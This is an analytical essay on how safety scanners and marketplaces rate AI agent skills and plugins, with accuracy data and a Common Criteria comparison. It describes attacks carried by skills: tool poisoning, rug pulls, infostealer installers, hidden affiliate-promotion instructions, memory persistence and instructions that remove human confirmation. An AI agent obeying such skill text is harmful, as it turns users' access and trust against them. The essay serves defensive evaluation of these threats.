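# Third-party safety ratings for AI agent extensions: incentives and credibility

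## What agent extensions are and who rates them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions for its user, such as opening files, running commands, calling web services and sending messages. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works across a person's apps and systems. According to TechInformed, users add abilities to it by installing "skills", many of them from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

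An agent extension is anything a user installs to give an agent new instructions, tools or access. A skill is one kind of extension. Anyone can publish on ClawHub, so users often know nothing about an extension's vendor (the developer or company that made it). To help fill that gap, a rater independent of the vendor inspects the extension and publishes a verdict, score or badge. Marketplaces and security companies began rating extensions in earnest in 2026, after attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub. A rating's credibility depends on exactly what the rater claims and what the rater stands to gain or lose by claiming it.

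### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder that must contain a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and often includes scripts. It may also hold reference material and templates. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent uses a skill. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are writing about their own marketplace and scanner. When a skill's short description looks useful for a task, the agent loads the skill's full text into its context window, the text from which a language model works out what to do next. The instructions can then direct the agent to read files, run commands, store information or send messages to outside channels. Because most of a skill is ordinary language, the danger often lies in what the text instructs a capable agent to do, and the folder may contain no malicious program.

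An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The server supplies a plain-language description of each tool, and agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, so an attacker can write orders into them ("tool poisoning"). An attacker can also attract users to a harmless server and change its tools later (a "rug pull"). Skills often send agents to MCP servers. Koc and colleagues cite audits in which the skill was not malware but the server it called introduced exploitable behaviour, so a good rating for a skill does not cover the server behind it.

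A plugin is a software package that the agent program loads as part of itself. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a plugin on ClawHub needs a manifest that identifies it, and a plugin with code must also include every file it declares as an entry point. Plugins can change basic functions of an agent, such as how it handles memory.

Any of the three gives a third party some or all of the agent's access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so whoever wrote the skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions without having to break into anything. Two malicious skills from May 2026 posed as assistants for people who trade on macOS computers. Each included a "prerequisite" that led to a web page with a scrambled command to run in the terminal. The command downloaded an infostealer,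 a program that collects passwords, browser sessions and other credentials.

### How many are malicious

The first well-known count came in February 2026, when the security company Koi's ClawHavoc audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*. Koi later raised the total to 824 as the marketplace grew. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, found that roughly 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covered 3,984 skills from several marketplaces and found far fewer, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads (just under 2%), though 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue.

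Later, larger counts give even lower shares of malicious skills. In a snapshot of ClawHub from 31 May 2026, the marketplace's own automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious (0.3%) and another 25,504 suspicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. ESET flagged around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or 1 in 300, as malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, draws on 35,878 submitted skills.

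The fortyfold drop in these figures between February and May doesn't measure how much safer skills became. Koi looked at a small marketplace in the middle of one attack, and ClawHub has since removed or marked the skills from those early campaigns. The raters also defined "malicious" differently, and each could count only what it recognised. The share of skills that are malicious is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs described attackers who cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

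### One skill's way through ClawHub

ClawHub Skill Guide is a skill that teaches an agent how to write skills that get clean ratings from ClawHub's scanners. A scanner is software that automatically inspects an extension and either passes it or flags it as suspicious or malicious.

A vendor uploads a skill with a single command. ClawHub checks that the vendor may publish under the chosen name, validates the files and the accompanying information, and stores the release as "pending", which means nobody can find it in search or install it yet. The security checks run on that exact set of files, and if they find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub does not publish the release. This is stricter than the process OpenClaw announced when it introduced scanning in early 2026, in which the scan ran in the background after the vendor had published.

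In mid-2026, when Koc and colleagues documented the process, the verdict was based on three kinds of inspection. One of them, static analysis, searches the code and text, without running anything, for known risky patterns: commands that execute other code, access to credentials, passwords left in plain view, and downloads from untrusted sources. It can detect that a script reads a password, but not whether the user would expect it to.

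VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines and reputation data on web addresses. ClawHub looks up a fingerprint of the whole bundle in VirusTotal's database and uploads the bundle if VirusTotal has not analysed it before. Under the arrangement OpenClaw announced, a language model also summarised what the code does from a security standpoint. ClawHub's audit page for Skill Guide shows the result "64/64 vendors flagged this skill as clean."

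NVIDIA's scanner, *SkillSpector*, focuses more on what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. It lists 64 patterns, from hidden instructions to permissions that go beyond the skill's stated purpose. A quick static pass finds possible issues, and a language model can then use context to discard false alarms. Each remaining issue adds points, from 5 for low severity to 50 for critical, and the total rises by 30% if the skill has executable scripts. A score up to 20 means "SAFE", 21 to 50 means "CAUTION", and anything higher means "DO NOT INSTALL". A single high-severity issue in a skill without scripts adds 25 points, enough for a caution. On ClawHub, these results are only advice to the final judge. Among other things, SkillSpector reported a low-severity issue in Skill Guide, with 88% confidence, because the guide gives a command for publishing a skill without warning that it sends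 local files to a remote service. This is a fair criticism of the text but little evidence of an attack.

ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, uses a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in nearly every case in the May snapshot) to give each skill a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The model receives the scanners' output along with information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. The main test is "coherence", the term OpenClaw's *Security Audits* uses for whether the name, summary, requested authority and actual content fit what a user would reasonably expect. Being powerful does not by itself count against a skill, since many useful tools need credentials or local commands.

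The user sees one of four labels: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level of low, medium or high indicates how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended. A skill that publishes posts to someone's account might be labelled Review and medium risk even if no one suspects its vendor of wrongdoing. Skill Guide's page on ClawHub shows a Pass above the install command. Users can report a listing after it is published and, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hide it.

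The scanners behind the label have kept changing. An early edition of the Security Audits page lists SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis. OpenClaw then added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that looks for vulnerability patterns in agent instructions, and the current edition no longer lists VirusTotal. A Pass from June may therefore rest on different tests than a Pass from December.

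### What a user of skills.sh sees

The web-hosting company Vercel runs the marketplace skills.sh and relies on three outside companies to audit its skills. Gen owns the Norton and Avast antivirus brands, Socket specialises in defending against attacks through open-source packages, and Snyk sells security tools to software developers. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the three companies enabled Vercel to audit more than 60,000 skills.

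Users can see the three companies' audit results on each skill's page, on a single skills.sh page that collects them all, and in the installer, which since version 1.4.0 has shown the results and risk levels before adding a skill. If the auditors flag a skill as malicious, the site removes it from its search results and popularity ranking. Someone with a direct link can still reach the skill, but gets a warning before installation.

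ClawHub is stricter and refuses to publish anything its checks find malicious. It also gives users a single verdict, whereas a skills.sh user who sees two passes and a warning has to decide which company to believe.

### Four things a rating may claim

Many people will read any green badge as "safe". A rater who gives one may be asserting any of these:

1. The extension contains no known malware.
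2. It has no dangerous permissions.
3. Its behaviour matches its description.
4. Its vendor has sound practices.

Real skills satisfy some of these and fail others. VirusTotal counts how many antivirus engines find a skill clean, which tests almost only for known malware. OpenClaw conceded in its announcement that harmful instructions written in plain language don't trigger virus signatures, and it told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

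A claim about permissions is a different matter, because a skill can be useful and accurately described and still be very powerful. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login. SkillSpector scored it 100, the worst possible score, while ClawScan rated it clean. Both results are reasonable, because the score reflects how much access users are granting and the verdict reflects that the access is disclosed.

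ClawScan comes closest to testing whether a skill's behaviour matches its description. In March 2026 it gave different verdicts, a few hours apart, on two skills that offered to check the safety of other skills and asked for the user's VirusTotal key. ClawHub's *Skill Review* (2026) reports a benign verdict because that skill did use the key to look up results. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) reports a suspicious verdict because the documentation promised VirusTotal checks, but the code only searched local files for patterns and exempted itself from the search. A skill can also match its description and still be rated malicious, as happened to a browser-automation skill on ClawHub whose vendor openly advertised that it could get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Koc and colleagues defend that decision by arguing that a marketplace may refuse to distribute tools for abuse even when the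 person installing them is not the victim.

The last of the four judgements is about the vendor. A vendor with a good reputation can still publish a flawed skill. ClawScan flagged a controller for Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, because it contained poorly disclosed channels through which commands could arrive without clear access control, though nobody suspected malice. But only a judgement about the vendor helps much in predicting whether later versions will be safe, which matters because attackers can publish harmless skills and add the malicious code later. ClawHub offers some evidence about vendors. It requires a plugin's name to match the account that publishes it, lets vendors tie releases to a particular public code repository, and forbids them to tag their own skills "verified", "certified" or "audited". These rules help establish where an extension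 came from, but not whether its vendor is careful.

### Why users need ratings and struggle to judge them

Users could read a skill before installing it, but few do. *Technical Report* (2026), a longer account of Snyk's survey, lists as one of the ecosystem's weaknesses that users often install skills without scrutiny because they trust the marketplace. Reading a skill would not always reveal a problem. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* warns of hidden metadata and of code that does more than its description says, and ESET has seen skills whose malicious intent appears only two or more stages after a harmless-looking first step.

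Users can't reliably judge an extension by using it, either. Unit 42 found a skill called money-radar that was presented as an adviser on banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and remittance services. Each time someone used it, the agent first fetched a list of about 60 products from the vendor's website, with instructions always to recommend them through links that earned the vendor a commission. The vendor could change the list at any time. Users got plausible financial advice and had no obvious reason to complain. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* points out that removing a bad skill may not end the harm, because instructions the skill wrote into the agent's memory file can remain. Agent extensions are close to what economists call "credence goods", whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary.

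Users also have trouble telling whether a safety rater is any good. If 1 skill in 300 is malicious, as in ESET's count, a rater that passed every skill without checking any would be right 299 times out of 300, and most of its users would never have a bad experience. Those who did might not notice, or might not connect a stolen password with a skill they had installed weeks earlier. The people who installed Claw Secure Auditor presumably mistook it for a safety rater.

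Three measures distinguish a good rater from a useless one better than the share of correct verdicts does. Sensitivity is the share of extensions deserving a flag that the rater flags. Specificity is the share of extensions not deserving a flag that the rater passes. Precision is the share of the rater's flags that are deserved.

In a hypothetical marketplace of 1,000 skills, 10 deserve a flag. A rater flags 8 of those 10 and 40 of the 990 good ones.

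| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Specificity | 950 of 990 | 96% |
| Precision | 8 of 48 | 17% |

The rater catches most of the bad skills and passes nearly all of the good ones, but five out of six of its flags are wrong because good skills far outnumber bad ones. If only 1 skill in 300 deserved a flag, the same rater's precision would drop to about 6%. The rater that passes everything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A scanner vendor can choose which of these numbers to advertise. NVIDIA, for example, gives a precision of about 87% for SkillSpector with its language model switched on, but precision does not measure how many bad skills a scanner misses.

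All three measures also require deciding which skills deserve a flag, which depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. SkillSpector's score of 100 for the meeting-notes skill is a false alarm if a flag means malware, but correct if it means extensive access to private data.

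## How often safety ratings of extensions are right

In early 2026, the big marketplaces had no independent list of which extensions should be flagged, so nobody could tell how accurate their scanners were. Researchers could more easily measure whether the scanners agreed with one another.

### How often scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, VirusTotal, ClawHub's static analysis and SkillSpector, on all 67,453 skills in the snapshot of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the catalogue. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the catalogue. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair of scanners.

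Much of this comes from how readily SkillSpector flags skills. It flagged 48.7% of the catalogue, against 7.8% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis, and it accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. Most of its flags can't overlap with those of scanners that flag so much less. VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison because they flag at similar rates. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged 586. Flagging at random at the same rates would have given about 340 in common, so the two scanners agree more than chance would predict, but not by much.

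Scanners also disagree about skills on the skills.sh marketplace. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of its skills. Three were those of the marketplace's auditors, Gen, Snyk and Socket. The other two were an open-source scanner from the networking company Cisco and the researchers' own classifier, which used GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, and all five flagged 33. Of the skills each auditor had scanned on the marketplace, Gen failed 13.8%, Snyk 7.7% and Socket 3.8%.

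Auditors sometimes give poor ratings to skills that use each other's products. In February 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) failed a skill that uses Snyk's tool, partly because the skill installs Snyk's package and Snyk was "not listed as a trusted source". In March, Snyk's *Security Audit* (2026) rated a skill that sets up Socket's tool as high risk, partly because its instructions contain a working access token. The skill's text describes it as a public demo token with limited permissions. Both auditors applied a reasonable rule, but users can learn little from either result about how dangerous the skill is.

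### Whether disagreement is a defect

Koc and colleagues call the disagreement "the finding, not a defect". They argue that the scanners inspect different risks (known malware for VirusTotal, risky instructions for SkillSpector). They compared the scanners' flags with ClawScan's final verdicts. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, and VirusTotal had flagged 12.7%. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. A marketplace that relied on one scanner would miss whatever that scanner misses, so they recommend using several in layers.

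Koc and colleagues' interpretation suits their employers, since OpenClaw runs a layered system of this kind and NVIDIA makes the scanner that flags half the catalogue. They may still be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because ClawScan's language model receives the scanners' results before it produces a verdict. If the model gives heavy weight to VirusTotal detections, VirusTotal will match the malicious verdicts whether or not its detections are correct. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that SkillSpector and ClawScan may make the same errors because both rely on language models, and that they measured agreement rather than correctness.

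Xiong and Zhang (2026), of Monash University, are more sceptical. In *After the Party*, they looked at ClawHub three weeks later and found that its three scanners (VirusTotal, static analysis and one based on a language model) disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had covered. They argue that weak overlap is ambiguous, because two scanners will overlap very little whether they catch different real problems or make different mistakes. Someone has to read the skills to find out which is happening.

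### An audit by human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang wanted reviewers to read exactly the files that each listing contained, so they used only the 276 June listings that matched a March 2026 archive of ClawHub in version and in every file. From these they drew 180 cases, 80 with at least one flag and 100 with none. Two experienced reviewers labelled every case separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then settled their differences by discussion. They decided that 69 of the 180 cases deserved a flag. The rates below are weighted to represent all 276 listings, with 95% intervals in brackets.

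| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% (56–78) | 61% (53–70) | 81% (76–87) |
| Static analysis | 75% (57–92) | 22% (17–27) | 95% (92–99) |
| VirusTotal | 51% (39–63) | 25% (19–31) | 85% (81–88) |

The scanner based on a language model missed about four in ten of the skills that should have been flagged, and the other two scanners missed at least three-quarters. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

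These figures also allow a rough test of the claim that the scanners complement each other. They imply that about 107 of the 276 listings (39%) deserved a flag. The language-model scanner caught 61% of those. A marketplace that acted on a flag from any of the three scanners would have caught about 65%, but it would have wrongly flagged 31% of good skills instead of 19%. On this pool, the two additional scanners mostly added false alarms. The sample is too small for the exact numbers to be reliable, and VirusTotal may still be useful for catching outright malware, for which the audit gives no separate rates.

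The pool is a serious limitation. It contains fewer than one in 200 of the listings, all skills whose current version already existed in March, and they may not resemble the rest of the catalogue. The reviewers also defined a flag much more broadly than "malicious", as any definite concern that warranted a human look. This included concerns about privacy or money, but access to something sensitive was not enough by itself. A scanner designed to catch malware will miss many such cases, and reviewers with a different threshold would have produced different rates.

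### Tests on known malicious skills

Scanners do better when the question is narrower. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from public research collections. Marketplaces use four of the six. Where a scanner can call a language model, they tried it with three different ones. These are some of the results:

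| Scanner | Language model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | none | 7% | 100% |
| SkillSpector | none | 52% | 83% |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 69% | 93% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 78% |
| Tencent's A.I.G | Qwen3.6 | 88% | 86% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95% | 82% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93% | 94% |

The best overall performer, skill-vetter, is a free skill that no marketplace in the comparison had adopted. The choice of language model matters about as much as the choice of scanner, but a badge that names only the scanner doesn't show which model was used. SkillSpector catches far more malicious skills with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6, but it also wrongly flags three times as many harmless ones.

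The test was probably easier than rating skills in a real marketplace. Researchers had built nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills from set patterns of attack, and scores were generally lower on the skills from real marketplaces. Yang and colleagues also excluded the real skills on which a rater's judgement matters most, which were those that were risky without being malicious or whose intent they could not determine.

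Results for the same scanner also vary widely between collections. With a language model switched on, Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 17% or 18% of the harmless skills in the test by Yang and colleagues. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner caught 68 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested scanners without language models on three collections, giving them only each skill's main text. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills, and SkillSpector caught none. SkillFortify caught 25% but wrongly flagged half of the harmless skills.

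Safety ratings of MCP servers have been studied less and appear to be less accurate. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked one scanner against 414 manual labels and found that 56% of its flags were correct. Precision was 79% to 93% for problems that a scanner can recognise from a fixed pattern, such as a dependency with no version limit, but only 17% to 24% for problems that depend on how a program later uses a value. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that Cisco's MCP scanner, in its offline mode, flagged 15.9% of sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of other sessions, so its flags did not help distinguish between them. The scanner inspects only the list of tools that a server presents, so it misses reworded attacks and changes to the server's internal logic.

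The labels used to check safety ratings are themselves open to dispute. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious, and they upheld the label for 95. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another.

### Why scanners get it wrong

Yang and colleagues read the findings behind the false flags. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local files that the skill needed to work. For example, a skill called clawcall, which makes phone calls for its user, was blocked for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key. In between 64% and 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, scanners with a language model detected the attack but let the skill through, either because they rated the severity too low or because a later stage discarded the finding. In 92 cases,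 skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but let them pass because the folder held no program that would carry them out.

Many false flags seem to come from judging a skill on its own. Skills on skills.sh often belong to larger GitHub projects, and the rest of the project may explain why a skill needs a password. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own classifier had rated high risk, and had a language model compare each one with its surrounding project. Of 2,887 combinations of skill and project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

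The result makes it likely that a large share of the flags would be dropped if reviewers looked at the context, but it doesn't show that 99.5% of them were false. An attacker who publishes a malicious skill can also write the project around it, and the model read only a few hundred lines of each project. Two people checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 of the projects they could still open to be benign, but a sample that small can't rule out that one in ten projects was bad. The test excluded ClawHub because its skills have no linked project to compare.

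The question a scanner asks its language model is another source of error. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied instructions that loosen human oversight, for example by telling an agent to publish code without asking for confirmation. They estimate that about one in seventeen English-language skills on GitHub contains such an instruction. Most of these instructions are there for convenience, but they remove a check that might stop a mistake or an attack. Sanko and Tian tested scanners on 400 labelled passages, 61 of which loosened oversight.

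| Method, all using GPT-5.4 | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 15% | 39% |
| SkillSpector | 46% | 27% |
| The model, asked directly about oversight | 61% | 71% |

The same model was far more accurate when asked about oversight instead of attacks. Nearly a quarter of SkillSpector's flags fell on passages that strengthened oversight, and one of its rules flags the instruction "do not auto-approve". The comparison favours the direct question, since Sanko and Tian wrote both the question and the definitions behind the labels, and neither scanner was designed to find instructions that weaken oversight. But a user who sees a pass has no way of knowing that the scan was not designed to find them.

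### What a flag or a pass is worth

A user who sees a badge wants to know how likely the extension is to be bad given the verdict, which can be estimated from measured error rates. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 extensions, 1% of them deserve a flag, and its scanner has the 61% sensitivity and 81% specificity that Xiong and Zhang measured for the language-model scanner.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
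|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve a flag | 61 | 39 | 100 |
| Do not deserve one | 1,881 | 8,019 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,942 | 8,058 | 10,000 |

Only 61 of the 1,942 flags are right, or about 3%. Of the 8,058 extensions that pass, 39 are bad, or about 0.5%. Installing only extensions that pass therefore cuts a user's risk of getting a bad one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200 per extension.

The 1% is an assumption. Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in just under 2% of the skills it surveyed, while the earlier study whose labels Yang and colleagues re-examined found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Under the Monash reviewers' broad definition, the share in their pool was 39%, which is why the same scanner had a precision of 67% there. The error rates might also change if a flag meant only malware. A rating's effect on the odds is easier to apply to other cases. With these error rates, a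 flag multiplies the odds that an extension is bad by 0.61/0.19, or about 3.2, and a pass multiplies them by 0.39/0.81, or about 0.48. Where bad extensions are rare, a flagged extension is therefore still unlikely to be bad.

A better scanner improves the reliability of a pass much more than that of a flag. If 1% of extensions are malicious, as assumed above, and skill-vetter has the error rates that Yang and colleagues found, an extension that passes has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being malicious, but only one flag in eight is right. So a marketplace that blocks everything its scanner flags would mostly block honest vendors, even with the best scanner in that test.

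In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running SkillSpector, without its language model, over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that Workloft, a small company, used or might install. It produced 276 findings of high or critical severity. None was malicious, seven pointed to real but minor issues, and the other 269 were false alarms. The same check then blocked nine of ten malicious skills they had planted. They kept the scanner and decided that a person should review whatever it blocks.

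### Badges without published error rates

Some raters publish accuracy figures for their own ratings. Snyk says its most severe category of alert catches 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and has a false-positive rate of 0% on the 100 most popular legitimate skills on skills.sh. Snyk chose both samples. Popular skills are probably easier to clear than a first upload by an unknown developer, and with zero errors in 100, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. If 1% of skills were malicious, a 3% false-positive rate would make roughly three in four of those alerts wrong.

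The figures for Tencent's A.I.G have a similar weakness. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that A.I.G, when run with the strongest language models, has an F1 score above 0.98 on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark Tencent helped to build. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues measured 0.87 on a sample from the same benchmark. They used a smaller model and may have scored more strictly, so the gap doesn't prove that Tencent exaggerated, but someone who saw only the first number would expect too much of A.I.G.

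Outsiders can't easily measure the error rates of the three auditors on skills.sh. Gen, Snyk and Socket run their scanners as remote services and keep the code closed, so Yang and colleagues left them out of their study. An average error rate also doesn't show whether a scanner gives the same verdict each time. When Yang and colleagues ran each scanner in their study three times on the same files, overall accuracy barely changed, but individual verdicts did. On one collection of skills from real marketplaces, SkillSpector changed its verdict for 57% of the skills and A.I.G for 64%.

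A user who sees a pass can't tell whether it halves the risk or nearly removes it, because weak and strong scanners produce the same green label. If malicious skills are as rare as the counts suggest, most flags are probably false alarms, but a vendor who asks for a review has no published error rate to cite. Neither users nor vendors have much reason to believe a rater's badge until the rater publishes how often it misses bad extensions and how often it flags good ones, measured on skills it did not choose.

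## When the vendor pays: Common Criteria evaluation

Some wrong passes are honest mistakes. Others happen because a strict verdict would cost the rater money, which is a danger whenever the vendor chooses the rater, pays the bill and can take its next product elsewhere. For a rater that cares only about money, leniency pays when

B > d × K

B is the fee and repeat business the rater gains from the vendor by passing a product it should have failed. The chance that someone exposes the wrong pass is d, and K is the rater's loss if that happens, whether from losing customers, paying damages or losing a licence.

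If B = $50,000, d = 5% and K = $500,000, the expected loss from leniency is $25,000, half the gain, so leniency pays. Honesty pays once d exceeds B/K, which is 10% here. If d stayed at 5%, K would have to exceed $1 million for honesty to pay. Many evaluators would refuse to pass a bad product at any price, so the condition describes only their financial incentive.

A rater is exposed only if someone finds the flaw and learns which rater missed it. If one in five missed flaws are found, and outsiders can identify the rater in a quarter of those cases, d is 5%. Naming the rater on every product would raise d to 20%, even if nobody found any more flaws.

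Vendors have paid for evaluations under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, for more than 25 years. Its record shows how much of this danger materializes and which safeguards help.

### How an evaluation works

From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency evaluated computer systems itself, at taxpayers' expense, under a standard known as the Orange Book. Anderson (2020) recalls in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, that each evaluation took two or three years, so evaluated products were always obsolete. European governments instead let vendors hire licensed commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, and Common Criteria adopted this model in the 1990s.

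A vendor that wants a certificate for a router, for example, first writes a Security Target, which lists the security functions the router is supposed to have and specifies which parts the evaluation will cover. Patel (2026), who used to perform evaluations at a US laboratory, writes in *SoK* that the laboratory tests the router against this document and examines nothing else. The vendor can also adopt a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of product, such as network devices or smart cards.

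The vendor then hires a laboratory that the authorities have approved. The evaluators follow the vendor's setup guide to put the router in the "evaluated configuration", the exact settings the certificate will cover. In much of the testing, they try to provoke failures. For example, they present the router with deliberately broken digital certificates and watch the network traffic to see whether the router rejects them for the right reason. They also search public sources for known vulnerabilities and try the attacks these suggest.

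The laboratory records its evidence in an Evaluation Technical Report and sends it to the national scheme, traditionally a government body. The scheme reviews the work and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. The public can read the Security Target and a summary called the Certification Report, but not the Evaluation Technical Report. The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

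The laboratory has a conflict of interest because it depends on the vendor for its income. The government's review is meant to address this, since the laboratory can't grant the certificate itself.

### What a certificate means

A certificate means that an accredited laboratory used the standard method to examine one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It doesn't mean the product is free of vulnerabilities. It also doesn't cover the next version, other settings, or any feature outside the evaluation's boundary, even the one customers use most.

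The boundary of an evaluation can leave out a great deal. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface.

A Common Criteria certificate is closest in meaning to a badge certifying that an agent extension behaves as described. In Common Criteria, though, the description is a formal document, which the vendor often writes with the evaluation in mind.

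### The PIN-entry devices

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shop customers enter their card PINs. Its maker advertised that the terminal had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for a recording device. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks when the Cambridge researchers published theirs in 2008. *Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, reports that the Protection Profile required that tampering with a single terminal should cost at least $25,000.

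The researchers asked which laboratory had evaluated the terminal and requested the certification report, but nobody would name the laboratory and they could not get the report. A licensed laboratory had done an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association, but no government body had reviewed it. APACS was careful to call such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" and not "certified".

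GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the UK's Common Criteria scheme, replied that the terminals were not its responsibility because nobody had certified them. This was correct, but it left vendors free to use the Common Criteria name for evaluations that GCHQ had never seen. Few buyers would notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Even Patel, a former evaluator, calls the terminal "certified" in a 2026 paper.

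There was no government review in this case, so it provides little evidence about whether such review keeps laboratories honest, but it does show what can happen without it. While the laboratory's name stayed secret, flaws found by outsiders could not harm its reputation. In the incentive condition, d was close to zero, so almost any fee would have made leniency worthwhile. It is unknown whether this laboratory was lenient or merely careless.

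### Whether laboratories lose their licences

A laboratory that loses its licence can no longer do this work, so the threat of withdrawal should make K large, but only if laboratories believe the threat. In 2009 Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many vulnerabilities were later found in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues knew of none in 2012 either, and reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Anderson wrote in 2020 that withdrawal "never happened" under the European scheme that preceded Common Criteria.

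No withdrawal for poor work appears to have become public since then, but this is weak evidence. BSI's *List of CC (Common Criteria)/ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria) testing laboratories* gives expiry dates for German laboratories' recognitions, so an authority could quietly decline to renew one. The UK stopped licensing laboratories when GCHQ left the scheme in 2019, but as a change of policy rather than a punishment.

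A lack of licence withdrawals could also mean that oversight is working. Schemes review each evaluation and can send weak work back, so they may correct a laboratory long before it deserves to lose its licence.

An episode from the late 1990s suggests a less flattering reason, which is that punishing a laboratory casts doubt on every certificate that rests on its work. The British government thought France's proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French side wrote a Protection Profile that suited French industry and had a British laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result rather than challenge a laboratory it had licensed itself, which would have undermined confidence in the whole system.

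Strictness also seems to vary between countries. In Anderson's judgement, Germany is almost impossibly difficult, the Netherlands is in the middle, and Spain and Hungary are lenient. Anderson does not measure strictness, but estimates that an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary. Since member countries recognise each other's certificates, a vendor could choose a lenient country as well as a lenient laboratory.

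### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 certificates and compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one listed vulnerability for 362 certified products, or about 7%. This is a minimum, because they could match only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but the share among all certified products is probably lower, since products are often added to the database because someone found a flaw in them.

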